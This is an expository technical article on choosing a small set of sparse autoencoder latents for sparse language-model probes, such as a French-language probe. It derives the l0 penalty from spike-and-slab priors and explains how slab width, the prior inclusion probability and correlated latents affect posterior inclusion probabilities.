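# Choosing a small set of model features for a sparse probe with spike-and-slab priors and single best replacement

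## Sparse probes, feature dictionaries and what it means to select the right features

A sparse probe is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property of a text, such as its language, from a few of the features inside a language model. Choosing these features is a variable selection problem, which statisticians have long studied in regression and genetics. Two of the methods from that literature look well suited to it. A spike-and-slab prior gives each candidate feature a probability of being selected, and single best replacement is a fast search that adds or removes one feature at a time. But a modern feature dictionary holds tens of thousands of candidates, far more than there are labelled texts, and some of them carry nearly the same information. Several subsets may therefore fit the labels about equally well.

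### Activations, probes and latents

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of numbers, called activations, and every layer computes a new version of that vector. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the vector that passes between layers has 2,304 entries. A probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, trained on these vectors to predict a label. If a probe separates French from other text using only the activations at layer 12, then those activations contain information about the language that a weighted sum can extract.

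In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues used k-sparse probes, which have at most k nonzero weights. They applied them to the individual neurons of seven of EleutherAI's open Pythia models, for more than 100 properties. One property was whether a passage from the European Parliament's proceedings is in French, and with k = 1 they found single neurons that are active almost only on French. Many other neurons respond to a mix of unrelated phrases. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more properties than it has neurons, so properties have to share neurons.

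A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network meant to undo the sharing. Its encoder maps an activation vector x to a longer vector f(x) in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder rebuilds x as a sum of learned directions, one per entry, each multiplied by that entry's value. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises nonzero entries. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, call the learned directions latents, to distinguish them from the features that the model itself may or may not represent. The word also refers to the dictionary entry as a whole, and the entry's value on a given text is its activation. Their release contains more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with widths from 16,384 latents to about a million. Together these SAEs have more than 30 million latents, though the paper notes that many probably overlap.

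Each latent is a candidate predictor for a probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no labelling tasks and trained probes on 2 to 1,024 texts. A probe could use 16 or 128 latents, taken at the last token of each text from dictionaries of 16,000, 131,000 and a million entries. Sparser probes remain a standard test of new SAEs. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports accuracy over 113 tasks with one or five latents per probe. A typical problem therefore has a few hundred to a thousand labelled texts and 16,000 to 131,000 candidate latents.

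### The selection problem

Let n be the number of labelled texts and p the number of latents. The vector y holds the n labels, say 1 for French and 0 for anything else. The matrix X has n rows and p columns, and its entry in row i and column j is the activation of latent j on text i. A vector β holds one weight per latent. The support S is the set of latents whose weight is not zero. Subtracting the mean from y and from every column of X removes the need for an intercept, and the selection problem is to find the β that minimises

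½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. In the second, ‖β‖₀ counts the nonzero weights, so it equals the size of S, and λ is a fixed penalty for each of them. Adding a latent lowers the total only if it cuts the first term by more than λ. *Bayesian l0 Regularized Least Squares* (Polson and Sun, 2017) uses this form and connects it to the spike-and-slab prior. Squared error is a simplification for probes, since a yes-or-no label calls for a logistic loss. One common compromise is to choose the support by a quicker criterion and then fit a logistic regression on the chosen columns, as Gurnee and colleagues do.

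Once S is fixed, ordinary least squares on a few columns gives the best weights, so the hard part is finding S. Among 16,384 latents there are about 10¹⁹ supports of size five. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need some 300 years, or about ten million years with 131,072 latents. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with p. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) describes how statisticians widely dismissed the problem as intractable, then solves some instances with mixed integer optimisation, a general method for problems with yes-or-no decisions. Gurnee and colleagues also proved some of their sparse probes optimal, but only for small k and only among the neurons left after a quick filter had removed most of them. For a full SAE dictionary, people use heuristics.

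### Predicting French, finding French, using French

Someone might train a French probe for any of several purposes, and the right subset of features can depend on the purpose.

If the goal is only to sort incoming messages by language, any support that classifies new texts well will do. The choice between two interchangeable latents can be arbitrary because it doesn't affect accuracy, as Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression*. Good prediction does not even require most of the true support. In *Bayesian variable selection regression for genome-wide association studies and other large-scale problems*, Guan and Stephens (2011) simulated traits that depended on 30 genetic variants among thousands. Their full model's predictions scored 0.315 on average, on a scale where zero means no better than guessing the mean. When they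 kept only the ten variants with the highest inclusion probabilities, the score was 0.313, even though ten variants can include at most a third of the true ones.

A researcher may instead want to identify the latents that carry the information. An arbitrary choice between latents is then misleading, because the selected latents are the result. If the data can't show whether latent A or latent B carries the information, a method that returns only A overstates the evidence. The answer also depends on the dictionary and the texts. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over whole passages, and they warn that a probe trained on such averages cannot distinguish a feature for French from a feature for French nouns. The choice of negative examples matters too, since a probe trained only on French and English text may select a feature that also activates on Spanish.

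The most ambitious goal is to find the features that the model itself uses when it processes or generates French. Neither y nor X records the model's behaviour, so more labelled texts do not help. One has to intervene, typically by ablation, which means removing a feature while the model runs and measuring how much worse it then predicts the next token. Gurnee and colleagues ablated neurons that are good markers of French by setting them to zero. Ablating one such neuron in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average. Ablating one in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised it by only 0.2%, so that neuron hardly affects the model's predictions.

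Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the latents of Gemma 2 2B by how much more active each was on French than on nine other languages, then removed the directions of the top two from the model's activations. The loss on French text rose far more than the loss on Spanish or Japanese. In some layers, removing both latents raised the loss on French by more than the two separate removals combined, so testing them one at a time would have underestimated their joint effect. In six layers, the second-ranked French latent was also one of the top two Spanish latents. A regression on only French and English texts could treat that latent as specific to French, because the data would include no Spanish.

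Guan and Stephens are reluctant to draw causal conclusions from regressions on observational data in general, but they argue that in genetics a nonzero weight usually does indicate a causal variant, or one correlated with it, because a trait cannot alter the genes a person was born with. In a probe the causation is reversed, since the latent is active because the text is French. A nonzero weight is evidence that a latent is informative about French given the other latents in the probe, which is much weaker than evidence that the model relies on it.

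### Correlated and near-duplicate latents

Two latents are correlated when their activations rise and fall together across the n texts. With centred columns, the correlation between latents j and l is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from −1 to 1. Near-duplicates are pairs whose correlation is close to 1. If the columns x₁ and x₂ are identical, the predictions Xβ depend on β₁ and β₂ only through their sum, so a weight of 0.8 on the first latent alone gives the same penalised error as a weight of 0.8 on the second alone. The penalty rules out using both but doesn't determine which to keep, and neither does a larger sample if the two columns stay identical in it. Wang and colleagues report that typical genetic studies contain many pairs of variants with correlations above 0.99, some of them equal to 1.

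How common near-duplicates are in an SAE depends on how one compares latents. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists comparisons by decoder direction, activation pattern, effect on the model's output and verbal explanation, and notes that these can disagree. Near-duplicates look rare when compared by direction. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that in some SAEs between 10 and 100 latents have a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour (1 would mean the same direction), and that these latents are atypical. Exact copies should be few because two latents with the same encoder weights are active on the same inputs to the same degree, and, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains, merging them would reduce the sparsity penalty without making the reconstruction worse.

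A probe's regression uses only the columns of X, so latents with dissimilar directions can still be hard for it to tell apart. For example, a latent for common French function words and another for accented letters may have directions with little in common, yet their activations could be almost proportional across a few hundred French and English passages. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) also describes latents whose decoder direction is correct but whose encoder almost never activates them, which leaves their columns in X nearly all zeros. Selection therefore depends on correlation on the labelled texts, which can change when the texts change.

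Some latents share a concept without being duplicates. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope dictionary in which one latent fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". A probe for the letter needs both, and its accuracy jumps when k goes from one to two. The correct support therefore includes both latents, unlike the case of two identical columns, where the second would be redundant.

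Even without any close pair, the weights are ambiguous when X has more columns than rows. If X has 1,024 rows and 16,384 columns, its rank is at most 1,024, so infinitely many weight vectors give exactly the same predictions on the training texts. Only the preference for few nonzero weights narrows them down.

### What it means for a stated probability to be right

If several supports remain plausible, a method should report how likely each latent is to belong to the true support. The posterior inclusion probability (PIP) of a latent is the probability, given the data and the prior, that its weight is nonzero. PIPs are calibrated when they match how often latents belong to the true support. For example, about 70% of latents with a PIP of 0.7 should belong to it.

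Checking whether posterior inclusion probabilities (PIPs) are calibrated requires simulated data, where the true support is known. Guan and Stephens sorted the PIPs from fifty simulated datasets into 20 bins of width 0.05 and compared the average PIP in each bin with the share of true predictors there. The two agreed reasonably well when the method estimated the overall proportion of nonzero weights from the data. When they fixed that proportion at a value five times too high or too low, calibration became poor, but the ranking of the genetic variants barely changed. A list of the top ten latents can therefore be sound even if their PIPs are poorly calibrated.

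Miscalibration can also vary across the range of probabilities. *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) applies the same check to links in simulated networks. Links with a stated probability above 0.8 had an average stated probability of 0.99, and 93.6% of them were real. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the average was 0.28 and only 6.7% were real, though that bin held just a few dozen links. Near-duplicates tend to end up in the middle of the range, because when two identical latents can explain the same effect, each gets a probability of about 0.5.

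In such cases, a statement about a group of predictors is more useful. Wang and colleagues define a credible set at level ρ as a set of predictors that has probability ρ or more of containing at least one with a nonzero weight. If the sets are calibrated, about 95% of those reported at the 95% level contain a true predictor. With two identical latents, the PIPs of 0.5 and a 95% set containing both can be correct at the same time. Credible sets can also be conservative. In *Improving the coverage of credible sets in Bayesian genetic fine-mapping*, Hutchinson, Watson and Wallace (2020) simulated fine-mapping, which tries to narrow a genetic association down to the responsible variant. They found that in most situations the sets contain that variant more often than the stated level.

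A method can be calibrated without being useful. If ten latents out of 16,384 matter, a method that gives every latent a PIP of 0.0006 is perfectly calibrated but does not help identify those ten. A useful method also has to give most latents probabilities near 0 or 1, or at least keep its credible sets small.

### The state of the evidence

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply a spike-and-slab prior or single best replacement to a language model's latents. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) adds a sparsity prior to spike-and-slab regression, but it selects among ordinary predictors rather than a model's own latents. The closest study is Enkhbayar's *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), which uses knockoffs instead. This method compares each latent with a synthetic copy that mimics its correlations with the other latents but has no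 further link to the label. Using 4,096 film-review sentences and a dictionary of 32,768 latents for the smallest Pythia model, Enkhbayar tested only the 512 latents with the highest average activation, which left out more than 98% of the dictionary. The method selected 129 of the 512 as informative about sentiment, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. That target depends on treating the latents as normally distributed, which is doubtful because they are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also could not check whether the target was met, because the truly informative latents are unknown.

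The case for the two tools therefore has to come from neighbouring work, some of which carries over better than the rest. The algebra linking the prior to the penalised error holds for any X, including SAE latents, as do basic properties of the search, such as the conditions under which it stops. Simulations can test whether a method recovers the true support and whether its PIPs are calibrated, but they use columns that are generated or borrowed from another field. Experiments on real activations use the right columns but have no true support to compare against, so they can measure only prediction and, with ablations, effects on the model. Genetics is the closest large-scale precedent, with hundreds of thousands of candidates, a few thousand observations and severe correlation. However, genetic variants exist independently of any fitted model, whereas a latent is the product of one training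 run and may not appear again in a second run on the same activations.

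## The spike-and-slab model and its l0-penalised mode

The l0 penalty and its size follow from the spike-and-slab prior in a few lines of algebra. The algebra also shows why the support that minimises the penalised error does not indicate how certain the selection is.

### From the prior to the posterior

The model is linear regression with normal noise: y = Xβ + e, where each entry of e has variance σₑ². Polson and Sun give every weight the prior

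βⱼ ~ (1 − θ) δ₀ + θ N(0, σᵦ²)

Here δ₀ is the spike, a point mass at zero, and the normal distribution with variance σᵦ² is the slab. The number θ is the probability, before seeing any labels, that a given latent belongs to the support. Someone who expects about five of 16,384 latents to matter would set θ = 5/16,384, or roughly 0.0003.

We can write each weight as a product βⱼ = γⱼαⱼ. The switch γⱼ is 1 (on) with probability θ and 0 (off) otherwise, and αⱼ is drawn from the slab in either case. The support S is the set of latents whose switch is on, and its prior probability is θ^|S| (1 − θ)^(p − |S|), where |S| is the number of latents in S. Adding one latent to a support therefore multiplies the prior probability by θ/(1 − θ), about 1/3,276 in the example.

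Given S and the weights, the likelihood of the labels is proportional to exp(−‖y − X_S α_S‖² / 2σₑ²), where X_S contains only the columns in S. Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood and prior. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping everything that is the same for all supports leaves

‖y − X_S α_S‖² / 2σₑ² + ‖α‖² / 2σᵦ² + |S| log((1 − θ)/θ)

The joint mode is the pair of support and weights that minimises this sum.

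### The size of the penalty

Multiplying by σₑ² turns the first term into the familiar half squared error. The second becomes a ridge penalty, which shrinks the weights towards zero, and its strength is the ratio σₑ²/σᵦ². Polson and Sun assume that the slab is much wider than the noise, so that this term is negligible. They also assume θ < ½, which makes the last term a positive cost for each latent. What remains is the l0-penalised squared error of the selection problem, with the penalty now fixed at

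λ = σₑ² log((1 − θ)/θ)

Earlier work in signal processing reached the same objective. *From Bernoulli-Gaussian deconvolution to sparse signal restoration*, which introduced single best replacement, derives the objective as a limit case of the spike-and-slab model. *Homotopy based algorithms for L0-regularized least-squares* specifies that the slab's variance goes to infinity in this limit.

With five expected latents among 16,384, the log odds log((1 − θ)/θ) are 8.09, so λ is 8.09 times the noise variance. Suppose a latent's column x is orthogonal to those already in the support, and let z = xᵀy / (σₑ‖x‖) be the usual test statistic for its weight. Adding the latent lowers the half squared error by σₑ²z²/2. The latent enters only if this reduction exceeds λ, which requires z² > 16.2, or |z| above about 4.0. If none of the 16,384 latents were related to the label and their columns were orthogonal,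 about one would still pass this threshold by chance. With 131,072 latents and the same five expected, the log odds rise to 10.17 and the threshold for |z| rises to 4.5.

Common default penalties are far more lenient. Yin, Ho and colleagues (2022) note in *Probabilistic Best Subset Selection via Gradient-Based Optimization* that for particular values of λ the l0 objective coincides with the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), two standard scores for comparing models. When the noise variance is known, AIC corresponds to λ = σₑ² and BIC to λ = ½σₑ² log n. If we interpret the solutions as joint modes, both penalties imply priors that few people would hold about a probe. AIC implies that about 4,400 of the 16,384 latents matter, and BIC with 1,024 texts implies about 500. About 140 irrelevant latents would pass BIC's threshold of |z| > 2.6 by chance.

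A k-sparse probe fixes the number of latents instead of λ. Polson and Sun point out that every λ leads to some size k, but some sizes are not optimal for any λ. Suppose the best supports of one, two and three latents have half squared errors of 60, 55 and 40. Two latents beat one only if λ is below 5, and they beat three only if λ is above 15, so no λ makes two latents optimal. This happens when a pair of latents is useful together but neither adds much alone.

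### One latent, several slab widths

Finding the joint mode means comparing supports by their single best set of weights, whereas the probability of a support averages the likelihood over all the weights the slab allows. The two criteria can give very different results even for one latent.

Malsiner-Walli and Wagner (2018), in *Comparing Spike and Slab Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection*, derive the PIP of a latent whose column is orthogonal to the others, assuming the noise variance is known. Let v = ‖x‖²σᵦ²/σₑ², which is the slab's variance divided by the sampling variance of the estimated weight. Their result then amounts to

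PIP / (1 − PIP) = θ/(1 − θ) × exp(½z² · v/(1 + v)) × 1/√(1 + v)

The first factor is the prior odds, and the second measures how much the latent improves the fit. The l0 rule includes the latent when the product of these two exceeds 1, with v/(1 + v) taken as 1. The last factor comes from averaging over the weights and has no counterpart in the l0 rule.

Suppose z = 5 for a column with ‖x‖² = 1,000, such as a latent standardised over 1,000 texts. The fit multiplies the odds of inclusion by about 268,000 and the prior divides them by 3,276, so the odds under the l0 rule are 82 to 1. If the slab's variance equals the noise variance, the last factor is 1/32, which lowers the odds to 2.6 to 1 and gives a PIP of 0.72. If the slab's variance is a million times larger, the last factor is about 1/32,000 and the PIP is 0.003, but the l0 rule still includes the latent.

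| Slab variance ÷ noise variance | PIP when z = 5 | z needed for a PIP of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.024 | 0.91 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 5.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 6.1 |

The top row shows the highest PIP this latent can reach. A narrower slab lowers the PIP again, since weights very close to zero can't explain the labels either. So even a latent that the l0 rule includes by a comfortable margin has at least a 9% chance of being irrelevant, given this prior on θ. With the slab variance equal to the noise variance, a latent that only just passes the l0 threshold of 4.0 has a PIP of about 3%.

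Statisticians call the collapse in the lower rows Bartlett's paradox, or the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. According to Mattei (2019) in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, Harold Jeffreys had noticed it by 1939, and Dennis Lindley and M. S. Bartlett made it well known in 1957. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) distinguishes Bartlett's effect, in which the prior gets wider while the data stay the same, from Lindley's, in which the amount of data grows while the test statistic stays the same. Both effects appear in the formula because v contains the slab variance and ‖x‖², which grows with the number of texts. With the slab variance equal to the noise variance and a thousand times as many texts, z = 5 would give a PIP of only 0.08.

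As the slab widens, it puts less probability near zero or any other fixed value, so the mathematics is not paradoxical. *Consistency of Bayesian procedures for variable selection* (2009) cites Christian Robert for this explanation. The labels in the example are consistent only with weights around 0.16 noise standard deviations. A slab whose standard deviation is 1,000 times that of the noise puts almost all its probability on weights that the labels rule out.

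We can also see this by predicting the labels one at a time. As Mattei describes, the averaged likelihood of a model factorises into its prediction for the first observation, its prediction for the second given the first, and so on. With an extremely wide slab, a model that includes the latent spreads its first prediction over values in the thousands, even though the label is either 0 or 1. This lowers its averaged likelihood by a factor of about a thousand compared with a slab of ordinary width. After a few texts the weight is well determined and the two models predict almost equally well, but the product still includes the poor early predictions.

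This is also why wide slabs cause no trouble when the support is already known. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that the constant that depends on the slab's width cancels when estimating the weights of a single model. It remains only when comparing models with different numbers of weights, as selection does.

Mattei's example with real data predicts ozone levels in New York from only three variables: wind speed, temperature and solar radiation. With a moderately wide slab, the results support including them. As the slab widens further, the PIPs of all three fall towards zero, even though the data are the same.

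The limit that justifies the l0 penalty is the same limit in which inclusion probabilities collapse. The conflict is less severe for a wide slab than for an infinite one. The ridge term is negligible when v is large, which is possible even if σᵦ² equals σₑ², as in the example, where v is 1,000 and the ridge term shrinks the weight by only 0.1%. But the PIP's odds have already dropped by a factor of 32. A slab wide enough to justify computing the l0 solution is therefore not evidence that the solution is a probable support.

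### Two versions of the joint mode

Even the claim that the joint mode ignores the slab's width depends on how one writes the model. Polson and Sun give every latent a value αⱼ, including latents whose switch is off. The slab's normalising constant then appears p times for every support and cancels. Yen (2010), in *A majorization-minimization approach to variable selection using spike and slab priors*, starts from the same prior but counts the slab's density only for the latents in the support. The constant now appears |S| times, and the penalty per latent becomes

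σₑ² [log((1 − θ)/θ) + ½ log(2πσᵦ²)]

This penalty grows without limit as the slab widens. In the example above, with units chosen so that σₑ² = 1, the penalty is 9.0 for the narrower slab and 15.9 for the wider one. Adding the latent reduces the half squared error by 12.5, so Yen's mode includes it with the narrower slab and excludes it with the wider one.

Yen's penalty also depends on the units of the activations. Dividing every activation by ten makes the weights, and hence the slab's standard deviation, ten times larger, which adds 2.3σₑ² to the penalty on each latent even though the model is equivalent. This happens because a mode is a peak of a probability density, and densities over different numbers of weights are not directly comparable. Averaging over the weights removes the problem because it assigns each support an ordinary probability.

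### The most probable support

For a general support, the averaging produces a determinant. Barbault, Kowalski and Soussen, in *Marginal MAP estimation of a Bernoulli-Gaussian signal* (2023), compare the joint mode with the marginal mode, the support with the highest probability after averaging. Let Γ = σₑ²I + σᵦ²X_S X_Sᵀ, the covariance of the labels implied by support S. The marginal mode minimises

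½ yᵀΓ⁻¹y + ½ log|Γ| + |S| log((1 − θ)/θ)

Solving for the best weights in Polson and Sun's version of the joint mode gives the same expression without the middle term. The determinant generalises the factor 1/√(1 + v) to many latents, and it depends on how the columns in S correlate with one another.

With one particular slab, the correction becomes very simple. Zellner's g-prior gives the weights in S the covariance gσₑ²(X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹, so that the slab is widest in the directions about which the data are least informative. If the noise variance is known and the columns in S are linearly independent, the most probable support under this prior is exactly the minimiser of an l0-penalised squared error, with

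λ = σₑ² · (1 + g)/g · [log((1 − θ)/θ) + ½ log(1 + g)]

For g = 1,000 and five expected latents among 16,384, λ is 11.6σₑ² and the threshold for |z| is 4.8. A search such as single best replacement can therefore look for the most probable support with no change to its code. *Bernoulli and Gauss Take a Look at the MAP* (2024), by the same three authors, reaches a related conclusion for the spike-and-slab model with independent weights, where a suitably re-parametrised joint mode can be a good surrogate for the marginal mode.

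The choice between the joint and marginal modes seems to matter more when the columns are strongly correlated. Barbault and colleagues (2023) simulated sparse signals using a 272 × 600 matrix from brain imaging, whose columns are strongly correlated. Each of the 600 sources was active with probability 0.05 or 0.01. At a given support size, the marginal mode missed fewer true sources and included fewer false ones than the joint mode. With moderately correlated random columns, the two performed about equally well. The comparison used a different optimisation algorithm for each mode, so some of the marginal mode's advantage may come from a better search.

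Even the most probable support is a poor summary of uncertainty. Suppose 50 latents with orthogonal columns each have a PIP of 0.3, and all the others have a PIP near zero. The most probable support is then the empty one, with a probability of 0.7⁵⁰, or about 2 in 100 million, although about 15 latents are expected to matter. The list of PIPs shows this directly, which no single support can do.

*Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) makes the general point that statisticians don't usually regard finding a posterior mode as a Bayesian method at all, since the purpose of Bayesian inference is to integrate over uncertainty. Polson and Sun agree that the posterior mean is preferable for estimating weights, and much of their theory tries to connect it to penalised regression. For a single noisy observation y of one weight β, the posterior mean under the spike-and-slab prior is

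E[β | y] = PIP × σᵦ²/(σₑ² + σᵦ²) × y

The slab shrinks the observation a little, and the PIP shrinks it further. Polson and Sun show that this posterior mean minimises (y − β)²/2σₑ² + φ(β) for some penalty φ(β). The penalty φ has no closed form, but they compute it numerically and find that it is smooth, with a sharp dip around zero. As the slab widens, the posterior mean comes to resemble hard thresholding, which keeps large observations unchanged and sets small ones to zero.

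The l0 solution resembles the posterior mean but isn't equal to it. The penalty φ differs from the l0 penalty, and the posterior mean is almost never exactly zero, so the posterior mean doesn't select latents by itself. The threshold also moves outward as the slab widens, as explained above. For regression with many predictors, Polson and Sun derive a similar formula for the posterior mean, but it requires XᵀX to be invertible, which is impossible when there are more latents than texts.

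### Choosing θ and the slab's width

θ has a more direct effect than the other setting, because the odds of inclusion are proportional to θ/(1 − θ). In the example with z = 5 and a PIP of 0.72, expecting 25 latents instead of five raises the PIP to 0.93, and expecting one lowers it to 0.34. A fivefold error of this kind ruined calibration in Guan and Stephens's simulations.

The usual remedy is to treat θ as unknown and give it a Beta distribution, which gives the number of latents in the support a beta-binomial prior. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner use Beta(1, 1), under which every support size from 0 to p is equally probable. There are vastly more supports of size five than of size one, so any particular support of size five is much less probable. With 16,384 latents, the prior log odds against adding the first are 9.7, and those against adding the fifth are 8.1. They fall because each latent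 already included is evidence that θ is higher. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* uses the stricter Beta(1, p) in its simulations. This gives the empty support a prior probability of one half and raises the log odds against the first and fifth latents to 10.4 and 8.8. Under either prior, the penalty is no longer a fixed λ per latent, so the standard l0 objective only approximates it.

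The slab's width matters less, provided that it isn't extreme. For a large v, the odds are inversely proportional to the slab's standard deviation, so quadrupling its variance halves them. Misjudging the variance by a factor of two hardly matters, but misjudging it by a factor of a million ruins the selection. A probe's labels also limit which widths are reasonable. If half the labels are 1 and half are 0, their standard deviation is 0.5, and the least-squares weight of a single standardised latent can't exceed 0.5 in size. Correlated latents can have larger weights that partly cancel, but a slab with a standard deviation in the hundreds is still far too wide. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* ties the slab's variance to the noise variance and sets the ratio to 1.

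One could also raise θ to compensate for a wide slab. *Theory of Optimal Bayesian Feature Filtering* (2019) notes that letting the prior probability of the null hypothesis depend on the slab's variance can keep the posterior away from the extremes. For the slab that is a million times wider, restoring this latent's PIP to 0.72 would require prior odds a thousand times higher. That would mean expecting about 3,800 of the 16,384 latents to matter, which gives up the belief in sparsity that motivated the prior.

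The g-prior is convenient because rescaling a latent's activations doesn't change its PIP. An independent slab gives every weight the same prior variance, so the result depends on the scale of each column, and one would normally standardise the columns first. A popular choice is g = n, which gives the prior about as much information as one observation. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner chose it because earlier work had shown that it makes selection consistent, meaning that selection settles on the right model as the data accumulate.

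The two kinds of slab give different results when predictors are correlated. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner analysed 231 psychiatric patients with 27 candidate predictors of a change in HDL cholesterol. They matched the overall width of the slabs, yet the PIP of one drug was 0.81 with independent slabs and 0.49 with the g-prior. Four predictors had PIPs above one half with independent slabs, but only one of them did with the g-prior. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner suggest the g-prior when the main aim is to avoid false positives, and independent slabs when it is to avoid missing a relevant predictor. For an SAE dictionary with many correlated latents, the choice of slab could change the selected support as much as a moderate change in θ.

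No choice of slab makes weak effects easy to detect. In simulations with 40 observations and nine independent predictors, Malsiner-Walli and Wagner detected every strong effect with all five priors they tested, but misclassified 41.6% to 43.3% of the weak and absent effects. They mention non-local priors as a possible improvement, whose slab has zero density at zero and so does not overlap with the hypothesis of no effect.

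Empirical Bayes estimates the settings from the data by choosing the θ and σᵦ² that give the observed labels the highest probability, averaged over supports and weights. Mattei reports that this works well in linear regression, and in the ozone example it selects a g far from the region where the PIPs collapse. Barbault, Kowalski and Soussen, in *Parameter Estimation in Sparse Inverse Problems Using Bernoulli-Gaussian Prior*, provide an iterative algorithm that estimates both settings for a sparse signal. A sparse probe has few nonzero weights, so the slab variance is hard to estimate. Even with five true weights observed without error, the estimate would have a standard error of 63% of the true variance. That is tolerable because the slab has a weak influence, but it leaves little reason to prefer an estimated width to a sensible fixed one. Estimating θ is more useful, since an error in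 θ carries over to the odds in full.

### Yes-or-no labels

The model assumes normal noise, but a probe's labels are usually 0 or 1. Squared error is still a reasonable approximation when the probe has very few latents. For the first latent, ranking candidates by squared error gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the score test from logistic regression, a standard test of whether adding a predictor would improve the fit. If σₑ² is set to the variance of the labels, the two statistics are also equal.

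The two diverge once the probe predicts well. Squared error penalises a prediction of 1.8 for a French text as heavily as a prediction of 0.2, although 1.8 is on the correct side. λ is also proportional to the noise variance, which depends on which latents are already in the probe. For balanced labels, an empty probe has a residual variance of 0.25, so λ is 2.0. If a good support reduces the variance to 0.05, λ becomes 0.4. Someone who keeps the first value throughout will stop adding latents earlier than the prior implies they should.

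A logistic likelihood avoids this because it has no separate noise variance. The joint mode then minimises the negative log-likelihood plus log((1 − θ)/θ) for each selected latent, again without the ridge term. With five expected latents among 16,384, a latent must raise the log-likelihood by more than 8.09 to be selected. An intercept-only probe assigns each of n balanced labels a probability of one half, so its log-likelihood is −0.69n, and no probe can exceed zero. With fewer than 12 texts, the possible gain is below 8.09, so even a latent that separates the classes perfectly would be excluded. This matters for comparisons like that of Kantamneni and colleagues, whose smallest training sets had two texts.

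Dropping the ridge term also causes a problem when the classes are perfectly separated. If a latent is active on every French text and on no other, the logistic likelihood keeps rising as the latent's weight goes to infinity, so no finite best weight exists without a slab. A sparse probe is meant to find such latents. And with more latents than texts, some combination will usually separate the training labels even if none of the latents is informative. The slab therefore has to stay in the objective. Yen extends the penalised approach to generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, with a ridge term alongside the l0 penalty.

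Computing PIPs is harder, since the average of a logistic likelihood over a normal slab has no closed form. Pólya-Gamma augmentation avoids this problem by adding a random variable ωᵢ for each text. Given these variables, the logistic likelihood has the same form as a normal one in which text i has response (yᵢ − ½)/ωᵢ and noise variance 1/ωᵢ. One can then average over the weights exactly, as in linear regression. A sampler repeatedly updates the support given the ωᵢ, draws weights for the latents in the support, and draws new ωᵢ given those weights. Texts that the probe already classifies confidently tend to get a small ωᵢ, so they have little influence on the next update. This removes the unwanted penalty on predictions that are too far on the correct side.

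Probit regression works similarly, by assuming that each label depends on whether a hidden, normally distributed score exceeds a threshold. Lee, Quiroz and Cripps (2026), in *How does academic performance affect self-efficacy?*, use this construction for parents' ratings of their children's school performance on a five-point scale; a yes-or-no label is the two-category case. They fix the variance of the hidden score's noise at 1, put a g-prior on the weights, and integrate out the weights whenever the sampler updates the support. The g-prior's penalty of ½ log(1 + g) per predictor then applies to the hidden scores as it does to ordinary responses, so switching to a probit or logistic model does not remove Bartlett's paradox.

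## What correlation does to inclusion probabilities

The PIPs calculated so far were for a latent whose column is orthogonal to all the others. Latents that carry the same information share their inclusion probability, so each can have a low PIP even when the evidence that one of them matters is overwhelming.

### Identical copies

Suppose k latents have identical columns, and a support containing at least one of them makes the labels 100,000 times more probable than the same support without any. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor, written B below. If each copy belongs to the support with prior probability θ, independently of the rest, the prior probability that none belongs is (1 − θ)ᵏ. Bayes' rule then gives

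P(at least one copy belongs) = B[1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ] / D

PIP of each copy = Bθ / D

where D = (1 − θ)ᵏ + B[1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ].

| θ | Copies | PIP of each copy | P(at least one belongs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.498 | 0.995 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.5005 | over 0.9999999 |

With θ = 0.001, a support with two of the ten copies is about 1,000 times less probable under the prior than a support with one, and it fits no better. Supports with exactly one copy therefore split nearly all the posterior probability equally, which gives each copy a PIP of about 0.1. With θ = ½, all 1,023 ways of including at least one copy are equally probable, and each copy appears in 512 of them, so its PIP is just above 0.5. The sensible choice is to keep one copy, but a rule that keeps every latent with a PIP above 0.5 would drop all ten when θ = 0.001 and keep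 all ten when θ = ½, although the labels are the same.

Ranking latents by PIP doesn't help. With θ = 0.001, an unrelated latent with a Bayes factor of 200 has a PIP of 0.17 and ranks above all ten copies of a latent whose Bayes factor is 500 times larger. *Bayesian Variable Selection Under Collinearity* (Ghosh and Ghattas, 2015) therefore recommends calculating joint inclusion probabilities for correlated predictors as well as the usual PIPs.

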